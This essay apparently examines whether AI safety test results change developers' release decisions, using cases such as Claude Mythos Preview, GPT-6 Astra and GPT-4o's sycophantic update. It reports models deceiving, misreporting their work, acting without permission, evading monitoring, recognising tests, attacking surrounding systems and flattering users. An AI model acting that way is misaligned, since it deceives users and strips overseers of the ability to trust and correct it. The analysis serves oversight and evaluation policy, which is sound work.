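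Open Philanthropy especially wanted tests that could "rule in" serious risks, meaning that a high score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. It suggested tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or longer. Such tests suit users like the authority in the table, which won't act unless a positive result is very reliable. They are less useful to a developer that has already added safeguards.

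A critic replied online that such tests would only feed an ineffective system. The critic considered developers' safety policies a form of public relations and thought people already knew enough about current models to respond properly. The critic also considered tests like Cybench (hacking tasks) and RE-Bench (AI research engineering) irrelevant to any decision.

One of the people behind the call answered that developers were not the main audience, and that voluntary policies should not govern these decisions in the long run. Many sceptics sincerely doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe, and tests might change their minds. Cybench and RE-Bench are useful but imperfect measures of two abilities that matter to the main threats. People already use them in safety policies and proposals for regulation, though nobody should expect them to settle what to do.

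The critic and the funder were thinking of different users. Someone who already wants to halt AI development would want the same thing after any likely result, so Cybench is worth nothing to that person. It could be worth a lot to an undecided official with some power. The funder's case therefore depends on such officials existing and on the tests being good enough to influence them. Open Philanthropy had some evidence that its work reached governments, since the British and American institutes had used benchmarks from an earlier round of funding to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. But this doesn't show that the results changed any decisions.

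In another online discussion, a participant proposed asking politicians and their staff which hypothetical test results would change their minds. The main objection was that these people are poor at predicting what they will believe later. One participant guessed that they would change their minds only once AI was automating everything around them. Others suspected that many tests were better suited to persuading people who work in technology.

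The objection is a good reason to distrust a vague answer such as "clear evidence of danger". Testers could get better answers by showing an official two invented one-page reports, one with a low score and one with a high score, and asking what the official would do the day after reading each. If the answer is the same for both, the testers should change the test, look for another official, or find out what else keeps the score from changing the decision. For example, the official might believe the high score but have no legal power to respond.

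### Naming the decision in the published result

Published results seldom include enough information for anyone to act on them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public tool that collects about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The tool shows what is missing from each record, with one view for researchers and another in plain language for officials and other general readers.

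For 96.5 per cent of the measurements, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, and for 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. In about half of the 181 cases where Reuel and colleagues could compare scores from several organisations, the scores differed by more than 5 per cent of the scale. On one general-knowledge benchmark, one organisation gave the model Llama 3.2 a score of 20.9 per cent and another gave it 61.8 per cent. An official whose decision depended on whether the model scored above 50 per cent would have acted differently depending on which report they read.

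Reuel and colleagues also drew up a longer checklist from a review of 52 papers. Testers who follow it explain which decisions the results will inform, and which outcomes would lead to specific actions such as stopping a launch or increasing monitoring. This is close to the three-question check, but the cards have no field for the answers. The cards describe what a benchmark measures and who should use it, but don't include a judgement of whether a score is good enough for a particular purpose, because the standard would vary between countries and uses.

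That is a sensible limit for a tool that covers thousands of models, since a hospital and a regulator would need different standards. The testers behind a particular result could still add the decision they had in mind. For a simulated attack on a company network, the entry might look like this:

| Question | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| What is the decision? | Whether to offer the model's hacking tools to every business customer |
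| Who will make it? | The developer's release committee |
| Which result would change the plan? | Two or more complete attacks in ten attempts |
| What would happen then? | Only approved security firms would get the tools |
| When does the result expire? | When the developer changes the model or its tools |

The developer should publish this entry before the test and afterwards add the number of steps completed in each attempt. Other readers could then apply their own standards. A bank might stop using the model after one complete attack, while a regulator might decide that two were too few to justify a restriction.

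Adding a new field to the cards would not be enough by itself. The cards already have a place for a link to a plan registered before the test, and Reuel and colleagues found it empty for every benchmark. They also warn that developers may present a complete record as proof of a good test, when it shows only that someone filled in the form. Publishing the trigger creates a further risk, because a developer could adjust the model or the scoring to keep the result just below it. An independent tester can reduce this risk by publishing the rule but keeping the exact tasks secret.

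Even so, a published rule makes a bad result much harder to explain away. If the model completes three attacks and the developer still offers the tools to everyone, its customers and regulators will know that it ignored its own rule.

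## Have test results changed what developers do?

A test result changed a decision only if the developer would probably have acted differently without it. Developers often publish a result and a decision together, which makes it look as though the result caused the decision even when it didn't. For example, Anthropic had already decided to turn on its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 whether or not anyone established that the model needed them.

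### What would have happened anyway

Suppose 100 developers in the same position get a bad test result, and 90 of them withhold their models. With a good result, 30 of those 90 would still have withheld them for other reasons, such as a lawsuit or a shortage of computing power. The bad result made the difference in the other 60 cases, or two-thirds:

share of decisions due to the result = (withheld after a bad result − would have withheld anyway) / withheld after a bad result

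If 80 would have withheld their models anyway, the share falls to 11 per cent. The formula assumes that a bad result never makes a developer more eager to release a model. This may not always be true because, as Leicht points out, frightening capabilities can impress customers.

Nobody can observe what a developer would have done without a test result, but some evidence can suggest that the result changed the decision. The best evidence is a plan documented before the test that the developer then abandoned. It also helps if the change came soon after the result and addressed the specific danger found in the test. A comparison can help too, if the developer treated a similar model with a better result differently.

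A test can be worth running even if its result does not change the developer's plan. In the worked example, a developer that intends to use standard safeguards changes its plan only after a positive result, which happens 27 per cent of the time, yet the test is worth 6.3. Counting changed decisions shows whether developers respond to bad news, but it is little help in judging whether they chose their tests well. The known cases are also a biased sample. A developer that drops a model may never mention it, and one that delays a launch for commercial reasons may prefer to say that a safety test caused the delay.

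### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of partners, for defensive security work only. It was the first time Anthropic had published a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, without making the model generally available. Working without human help in tests, Mythos Preview had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic cited these findings in the system card as its reason for limiting the release, which was meant to let defenders use the model first.

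Anthropic had put its previous models on general sale, so we can infer that it probably planned to do the same with this one. The restriction also closely fits the hacking results, the only ones that gave Anthropic a strong reason against a general release. It responded to them by choosing partners who would use the model to find and fix flaws. Its other assessments gave it little reason to hold back. It thought the risk from new kinds of biological weapon would stay low even after a general release, and it rated the risk from the model's own misbehaviour as very low, though higher than before.

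In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts Mythos Preview with GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI initially withheld as a precaution because the company did not know what the model might do. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic knew of specific attacks that anyone with a credit card could have attempted.

Anthropic may have had other reasons for limiting access to Mythos Preview, such as lacking the computing power to serve a large model to everyone or wanting the publicity that a model too dangerous to sell attracts. Price alone probably doesn't explain the decision, because Anthropic later offered the public Claude Fable 5, which is slower and more expensive than Opus 4.8, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. However, the company may have had more computing power by then. The publicity explanation is weaker still, since the UK AI Security Institute independently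 found that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking.

A footnote in the system card adds that the decision did not stem from the requirements of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. One critic online took this to mean that the policy had failed to control the release. Someone else replied that it only meant Anthropic had handled this specific danger separately. Both could be right, because Anthropic's assessment under the policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, so no formal threshold applied to the hacking results. Those results seem to have changed the release without any if-then commitment requiring it.

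An earlier decision about the same model also depended on a test. Anthropic saw signs during training that the model would be very capable, so for the first time it held a 24-hour alignment review before giving a model to staff widely. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February. The result didn't change the plan, but the review gave Anthropic a chance to stop the rollout.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

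OpenAI concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. A model is Critical under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human intervention.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, from start to finish, when given only a broad goal.

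OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and monitoring of Astra wherever it worked as an agent. OpenAI later confirmed that the August finding was why its monitoring rule is stricter for Astra than for other models.

This is good evidence that the result changed what OpenAI did. OpenAI acted within a day, and the extra requirement applied only to Astra, the model with the worrying result. The July break-in at Hugging Face can explain the general rule but not the extra requirement, because Astra had played no part in the break-in.

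*Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, in which a model must develop attacks from known flaws. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. All 20 were in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Astra took control of the target program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. In the process, it also found and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) that nobody had planted.

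Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that took effect when the browser opened a web page, escaped the browser's sandbox, and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level.

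OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to the advanced hacking abilities, and planned to give vetted defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The public version, released on 3 September, refuses to write even demonstration exploits, and business customers can't use it until an administrator turns it on, according to The Next Web (2026).

OpenAI would probably have set some limits even without the Critical finding, because it was already planning as though each new model could reach High, the level below Critical, and had strengthened its safeguards against hacking with every launch since February. The finding probably made the limits tighter and the launch later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, and OpenAI expected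 more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. A company that only wanted publicity would have had little reason to annoy its customers.

The evidence that the Astra result led to the two-week training pause is weaker. In August OpenAI gave both the result and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons for slowing down, but in September it described the pause as a response to the break-in.

Good results also helped Astra get released. OpenAI had built a trap from the hardest tasks in the test that led to the break-in, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

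Other results were less reassuring. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the UK institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain. Transformer reported at the launch that Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models and remarkably aware of being tested. If Astra recognised OpenAI's trap, its perfect record in that test is weaker evidence of good behaviour. These findings didn't stop OpenAI from releasing Astra, though they may have influenced the safeguards, which included extra monitoring.

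### GPT-6.1 Astra

Unlike the other two cases, the next one involves a model with a planned launch date. OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

The results came from alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relays a report that GPT-6.1 was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. The model also continued tasks without asking for permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Free Press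 Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says the original report did not name those evaluations.

OpenAI had presented GPT-6.1's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, as a significant step forward in staying within its authorised scope. GPT-6.1 was better in one respect, because it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports Jain's view that it is hard to train a model to keep working past obstacles and still stay within its permissions. OpenAI planned to find out why the model had got worse and to keep refining it for future versions.

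OpenAI faced other pressures at the time. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* mentions a Senate hearing that week on rogue AI agents and a request by Florida's attorney general for an injunction against new models without outside safety checks. OpenAI had also just paused all training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, after an agent got past its internet restrictions. That agent was a different model, but the pause could have delayed GPT-6.1 too. Altman had recently called for slower development.

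OpenAI's next steps suggest that these pressures were not enough on their own. By November, while the controversy over rogue agents continued, it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had stronger hacking skills and was the first model it had released at the High level for improving AI itself. The system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the new model's alignment results as similar to those of GPT-6 Astra on most tests. So within a couple of months, OpenAI withheld a model that did worse than GPT-6 Astra and released one that did about as well. A pause in work with tools would also explain a delay better than it would explain a cancellation.

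The test results therefore very probably changed the decision, although almost everything known about the case comes from OpenAI. The case may still be a poor guide to harder ones, because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and OpenAI had a replacement ready soon afterwards. A developer would find it much harder to give up a well-behaved, profitable model because a test suggested it could help someone build a weapon.

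OpenAI also made a smaller change to GPT-6.2. After finding that the new models had become easier to jailbreak, it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz considers this only a partial fix, but OpenAI probably wouldn't have made it without the test result.

### The commitment that Anthropic dropped

Policies show how a developer intends to respond to future test results. Many readers understood Anthropic's earlier policies as a promise to pause if a model crossed a threshold before the required safeguards were ready. Version 3, from February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it will pursue whatever other developers do from a more ambitious list it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes a roadmap of its own plans, and it describes the goals as nonbinding but promises to grade its progress on them publicly.

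The same test result can therefore lead to a milder response than before. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors in a Risk Report, and describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. Explaining the decision in this way is far less burdensome than pausing.

Karnofsky, who led the change, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He never saw unilateral pauses as a core goal of such policies. He doubts that one company's pause would do much good while others kept going, and he thinks some competitors would see it as an opportunity. He does not believe any leading developer would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. If he is right, a positive result under the old rules would probably have led Anthropic to rewrite the policy, and the tests for its highest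 thresholds never had as much influence as the policy implied.

Karnofsky argues against keeping the promise until a model came close to breaking it. He says it was already distorting Anthropic's work every day, and that abandoning it at the last moment would have sent other companies a worse message. He also accepts that the flexibility that lets a company do the right thing would let it do nothing.

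He believes the old policy made Anthropic's models better at resisting jailbreaks on weapons questions. Building that resistance required many departments with different priorities to cooperate, and a publicly declared goal made that easier. Staff who wanted to weaken the filters knew that the company would have to explain the change in its next public update. The policy's effect on security was more mixed. It led to stricter limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, which make it harder to steal a model's weights, but it may have drawn attention away from more ordinary protections.

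These effects came mostly from having a goal and a deadline, before any test showed that a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky concludes that such goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The higher thresholds required protection that he considered out of reach, which made them harmful in another way.

### Pressure on the people who judge the results

If Anthropic had declared that a model was over one of its higher thresholds, the old policy would have called for a pause that could have badly damaged the company, with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

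A commitment can therefore make a test more relevant but less reliable. Suppose a developer with no commitment would ignore 60 per cent of positive results. The standard test from the worked example, worth 6.3 when the developer always acts on it, is then worth only 2.5. A binding commitment forces the developer to act on every recorded positive, but it also gives the assessors a reason to record some positives as negatives. If they do this with a third of the positives, the test is worth 4.2, so the commitment still helps. If they do it with 70 per cent, the test is worth 1.9, and the developer would have done better without the commitment.

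The commitment improves the developer's own decisions as long as assessors explain away a smaller share of positives than managers would otherwise have ignored. Everyone else is worse off when assessors explain away a positive than when managers ignore it, because a government can still read a recorded positive that the developer did nothing about. If assessors turn a third of positives into negatives, the chance that a model with a recorded negative is dangerous rises from 1.4 to 4.9 per cent, and outsiders won't know that it has risen.

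Developers are most tempted to interpret results in their own favor when the evidence is vague. Mythos Preview achieved top scores on many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company relied more on trends and its staff's impressions. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It also admitted that it found oversights late in its evaluations that could have led it to underestimate the model. Anthropic had already dropped its pause commitment, so fear of a mandatory pause can't explain the conclusion, but a company about to release its best model has other reasons to prefer finding that the model is below the threshold.

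OpenAI declared Astra Critical even though its framework then required stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, which shows that burdensome consequences don't always prevent a positive finding. But OpenAI could put those safeguards in place within weeks and then launch. This fits Karnofsky's view that achievable requirements cause less distortion. It doesn't show how OpenAI would have judged Astra if a Critical finding had meant stopping for years.

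The counterargument is that a developer can easily ignore a result that has no consequence. Its managers can call the finding preliminary, add some monitoring and keep the launch date. Leicht's worry that people will get used to ignoring results applies here too. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview although no rule required it, but that decision depended on the judgement of the people in charge. Different managers, or the same ones with a competitor about to launch, might have decided otherwise.

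Developers can reduce both problems by choosing consequences they could realistically carry out, such as limiting access until a specific safeguard works, and by having people with no stake in the launch judge the evidence. Anthropic's current policy requires outside experts to review its Risk Reports in some circumstances, with little or nothing redacted. In February, Anthropic judged that its models were not yet capable enough to require this, though it was running trials. Outside reviewers make it harder for a developer to explain a result away in private, although the developer still has an incentive to do so.

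### Reports without a pass mark

It's also easier to explain away a bad result if nobody said beforehand what would count as one. Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked AI companies' safety practices, criticises them for not stating in their reports which results would be dangerous. In a review from around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, he noted that Google DeepMind scored most of its tests from 0 to 4 without deciding in advance which score would be worrying. OpenAI had broad risk levels but had not tied them to scores on particular tests. He thought these two companies and Anthropic were doing poorly at setting thresholds and planning responses, but acknowledged that the quality of individual tests might matter more than anything on his checklist.

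OpenAI has since introduced automated tests with preset scores, but the criticism still applies to its biggest decisions. Its definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems without giving a number. *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it, but not what rate would have been too low for release. The public doesn't know which two evaluations GPT-6.1 did worse on. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2, even though it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports and was better at evading monitoring in some tests. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed or OpenAI lowered it.

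Anthropic has offered two explanations that could serve as replies. It says fixed thresholds turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected, so a precise pass mark might give a false sense of accuracy. It also says a developer with suitable safeguards already in place has less need to determine whether a model crossed a threshold, so its reports may go into less detail on that question.

The second reply is consistent with the decision theory, as long as only the developer's own decision is at stake. The first is a fair objection to treating one score as proof of danger, but a developer could still state a rough rule, such as delaying the launch if a model deceives users noticeably more often than its predecessor. OpenAI appears to have followed something like this rule with GPT-6.1. If it had published the rule in advance, the case would be much stronger evidence that test results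 can stop a release.

Stein-Perlman also suggests a way to publish more without giving away dangerous material. Developers could share their full tests privately with governments, other developers and outside evaluators, and publish a small, partly random sample of them with records of what the model did.

### The cases compared

| Decision | Evidence that a result mattered | Main rival explanation | Did the result change it? |
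|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | The previous model had improved on some weapons-related tasks | Anthropic had chosen the safeguards before testing was complete | Unclear |
| Mythos Preview for selected partners only | Anthropic had sold earlier models generally, and the limits match the hacking results | Limited computing power, publicity | Probably changed |
| Monitoring of all tool use by GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI acted within a day and applied the rule only to Astra | General tightening after the Hugging Face break-in | Changed |
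| Limits on GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities at launch | The limits followed the Critical finding and inconvenience customers | OpenAI was already strengthening safeguards with each launch | Probably changed |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | OpenAI gave the Astra result as one of two reasons | The Hugging Face break-in | Unclear |
| Cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI dropped a planned launch, then released a model with better results | Legal and political pressure, the pause in work with tools | Changed |
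| New refusal limits for the GPT-6.2 models | OpenAI adjusted them after finding weaker resistance to jailbreaks | None obvious | Changed |

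## Which risks go untested because nobody plans to act on the result?

Every decision in that table concerned a danger the developer was already looking for. OpenAI and Anthropic had tests for hacking and misbehaviour, so a bad result could reach the people in charge of a release. If nobody tests for a risk, no result can reach them, and the risk may stay untested because nobody has decided what to do about it.

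### How the loop works

Suppose a developer has never planned a response to some risk, such as manipulation of the model's users.

1. With only one course of action available, no test result could change the decision, so the calculation puts the value of any test at zero.
2. The developer spends its testing budget on other risks.
3. No evidence about manipulation appears, so people's estimates of the danger stay where they were.
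4. Without evidence, nobody can justify writing a capability threshold or paying for a safeguard, so the developer still has no planned response.

Some risks drop out even earlier, when organisations begin risk management by deciding what it will cover. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that this choice determines which impacts get attention, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. If a risk is never listed, nobody calculates what a test for it would be worth.

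A variation on the worked example shows how the loop can block worthwhile work. The developer again puts the chance of danger at 10 per cent, but this time the strong safeguards don't exist yet. Designing them and running the standard test would each cost 2.

| What the developer has | Expected loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | |
| Safeguards only | 10 | 0 |
| Test only | 10 | 0 |
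| Both | 3.7 | 6.3 |

Using the safeguards on every model costs 10, which is no better than going without them. If the safeguards team and the testing team each ask whether their own project alone is worth its cost of 2, both will conclude that it isn't. Together, the two projects cost 4 and gain 6.3.

With these figures, the loop blocks worthwhile work only when the chance of danger is between about 7 and 12 per cent. At 5 per cent, the two projects together are worth only 2.2, and the developer is right to skip both. Above 12 per cent, the safeguards are worth designing even without a test. The loop does more damage when the estimate is wrong. If everyone guesses 3 per cent but a test would show 30 per cent, nobody will run the test.

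People also leave risks untested for reasons that have nothing to do with a missing response:

| Reason for not testing | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | A small model that can't follow laboratory instructions | Testers would skip it even if a response were ready |
| Poor methods | Slow changes in what a whole population believes | Testers try, but can't interpret the results |
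| Cost | An eight-week laboratory trial | Testers want the result, but can't find the staff or money |
| No planned response | Excessive flattery by chatbots, before April 2025 | Researchers study the risk, but nobody uses their work to decide on releases |

Several of these can apply at once, and the loop can make the others worse. For instance, methods stay poor when nobody has a reason to improve them.

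### US chemical law before 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 created a similar loop in American law. Before the Environmental Protection Agency could require a company to test a chemical already on the market, it generally had to show either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that companies made it in large quantities and substantial amounts reached people or the environment. It also had to show that existing data were inadequate.

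The best evidence that a chemical might be risky usually comes from testing it. About 62,000 chemicals were on the market when the agency began its reviews in 1979. By 2005 it had required tests of fewer than 200 of them, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government. The loop wasn't the only reason the number was so low. A testing rule could take years to write, and the agency obtained some data through voluntary programmes instead.

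Congress changed the law in 2016 so that the agency can order tests to help it decide which chemicals to prioritize, without first finding that those chemicals might be risky.

AI developers are better placed than the agency was, because they don't need permission to test their own models. Their version of the loop depends on budgets and habits, which managers can change much faster than Congress can change a law.

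### What developers' frameworks cover

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' safety frameworks, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The team works for SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management.

Nine of the 12 companies monitor two to four risk domains. The usual choices are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Only Google DeepMind covers all four.

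A short list of risks could be sensible if companies explained it, but most don't. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an Emirati company, scored above 10 per cent for documenting why they left risks out. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk but don't say which criteria the excluded risks fail.

Cohere, a Canadian developer, does explain why it excludes radiological and nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves. It says research on these dangers is "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Poor methods are a fair reason to distrust a particular result, but ignoring a risk indefinitely because of them leads back into the loop, since methods improve only if somebody works on them.

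None of the 12 companies commits to a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. Amazon and G42 mention that attack exercises might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for emerging ones. OpenAI's first framework, a 2023 beta, did include a process for identifying "unknown unknowns".

These scores measure what companies promise in one document, so a company that does more than it promises will look worse than it is. Anthropic described open-ended attack exercises in 2022, for example, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for work outside the framework. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The finding about unexplained exclusions is more reliable than the scores, because anyone can check whether a document contains an explanation.

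### What public benchmarks cover

Another way to measure coverage is to count test questions. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's Code of Practice lists. An AI model did the sorting, after the researchers checked its judgements against expert labels for 597 questions.

| What the questions test | Number of questions |
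|---|---|
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Acting without supervision | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Over 100,000 of the questions touch on the tendency to make things up, mostly because the researchers counted wrong answers to factual questions as examples of it.

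The zeros are less alarming than they look, because nobody designed the six benchmarks to detect hackers or rogue models. The benchmarks include a general-knowledge exam, a test of common sense and a test of social bias. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and developers' specialised and confidential tests. Cyber ranges, such as the AI Security Institute's, test hacking far more directly, so the 31 exam questions are almost no guide to how well testers cover it.

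The study is more useful as a warning about how evaluation questions are counted. By one of its measures, 88.2 per cent of all the questions bear on harmful manipulation, but nearly all of those are about made-up facts or social bias, which the researchers treated as components of manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3 per cent, concern the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. A developer could truthfully report many "manipulation-related" questions without having measured whether its model can change anyone's mind.

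Prandi and colleagues attribute the imbalance to researchers worrying about bias and false statements long before models could act on their own, and to exam questions being easy to mark. For these benchmarks, this is probably a better explanation than the loop.

### What worries 272 experts

To judge whether testers are neglecting an important risk, one also needs an independent list of which risks matter. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks in three rounds from September to November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own.

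For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was above 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming companies and governments took no new precautions. With practical, cost-effective precautions, it was still above 10 per cent for five.

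The next table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 without new precautions | Can testers examine it in a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | Yes, and most frameworks cover some of them |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | Yes, and most frameworks cover them |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | Hardly, because it depends on who owns and controls AI |
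| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | No, because it depends on how companies and countries behave |
| False information | 12.8% | Partly, through tests of accuracy |

The gap between the 24 risks and the two to four that a framework covers is smaller than it appears, because frameworks already include much of what the experts ranked highest, and testing a model can't show whether companies are racing one another. Saeri and colleagues observe that some causes of these risks are matters for competition policy and labour protection rather than for developers' safety teams.

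Persuasion is the clearest gap that testers could fill. The experts' definition of dangerous capabilities includes persuasion, and 22.1 per cent of them chose disinformation and influence as one of their three greatest concerns. Only weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent) and power centralisation (23.5 per cent) ranked higher.

The percentages should not be taken literally. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 per cent likely. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures in this way, because the risks overlap and are probably correlated. There are other reasons for caution too:

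- The experts specialise in AI risk and have no record as forecasters. Earlier research found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.
- People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.
- Experts gave these probabilities only for risks they knew well, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.
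- The levels of harm do not match across categories. An authoritarian government that nobody can remove might be far worse than a loss of $100 billion, but both count as catastrophes.

The study also didn't cover whether anyone could reduce each risk, or at what cost. It can suggest where to look for neglected dangers, but testers need to know what responses are possible before deciding what to measure. Its rankings also depend on what the experts were asked. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among their concerns but twentieth by severity. That risk includes people trusting a chatbot too much, which became a practical problem for OpenAI in April 2025.

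### GPT-4o's flattering update

On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing a GPT-4o update to ChatGPT users, which it soon withdrew. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the sycophantic new version not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

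OpenAI had made several changes at once, including one that rewarded the model in training when users gave its answers a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality | Results were generally good |
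| Safety tests that could block a launch | Mainly malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | They did not stop the launch |
| Conversations with expert staff | Whether the model behaved well in practice | Some testers thought that it felt slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of the tests OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work had not become part of the release process. OpenAI had some tests of hallucination and deception, but used them mostly to track progress rather than to block a launch.

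The company then had to choose between the testers' unease and the favourable numbers, and it released the update. Over the weekend it saw that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The loop partly explains this failure. OpenAI knew about sycophancy and could study it, so ignorance and poor methods don't fully account for the missing test. Behaviour of this kind was not a formal reason to stop a launch, so OpenAI had little reason to build a release test for it. Research continued separately, but no decision depended on it.

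But the loop doesn't explain why OpenAI went ahead after its testers raised doubts. By then it had evidence and could have delayed the update. The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the testers' impressions. The user trial was also a poor check for flattery, because people tend to give high ratings to a model that flatters them.

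A sycophancy test alone might therefore have made no difference. If OpenAI had used the score to track progress, as it did with hallucination scores, it could have noted a bad result and released the update anyway. The company also needed a rule requiring it to act on the result.

OpenAI afterwards began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It also promised to act on rough measurements or staff impressions even when user trials look good, and planned to let volunteers try some models before release. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months later is consistent with this change, though by then OpenAI had other reasons to worry about deceptive agents.

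So OpenAI broke out of the loop because of a public failure rather than a test. That was tolerable with GPT-4o because the fault became obvious within days and the company could restore the old version. Waiting for a public failure would be a bad way to learn about a danger that users can't see or a developer can't reverse.

### Two developers, opposite choices on persuasion

Persuasion was one of the four risks that OpenAI tracked in its first framework, alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), removed it. The company now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

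- Plausible: someone can trace how the capability would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: testers have, or could build, tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
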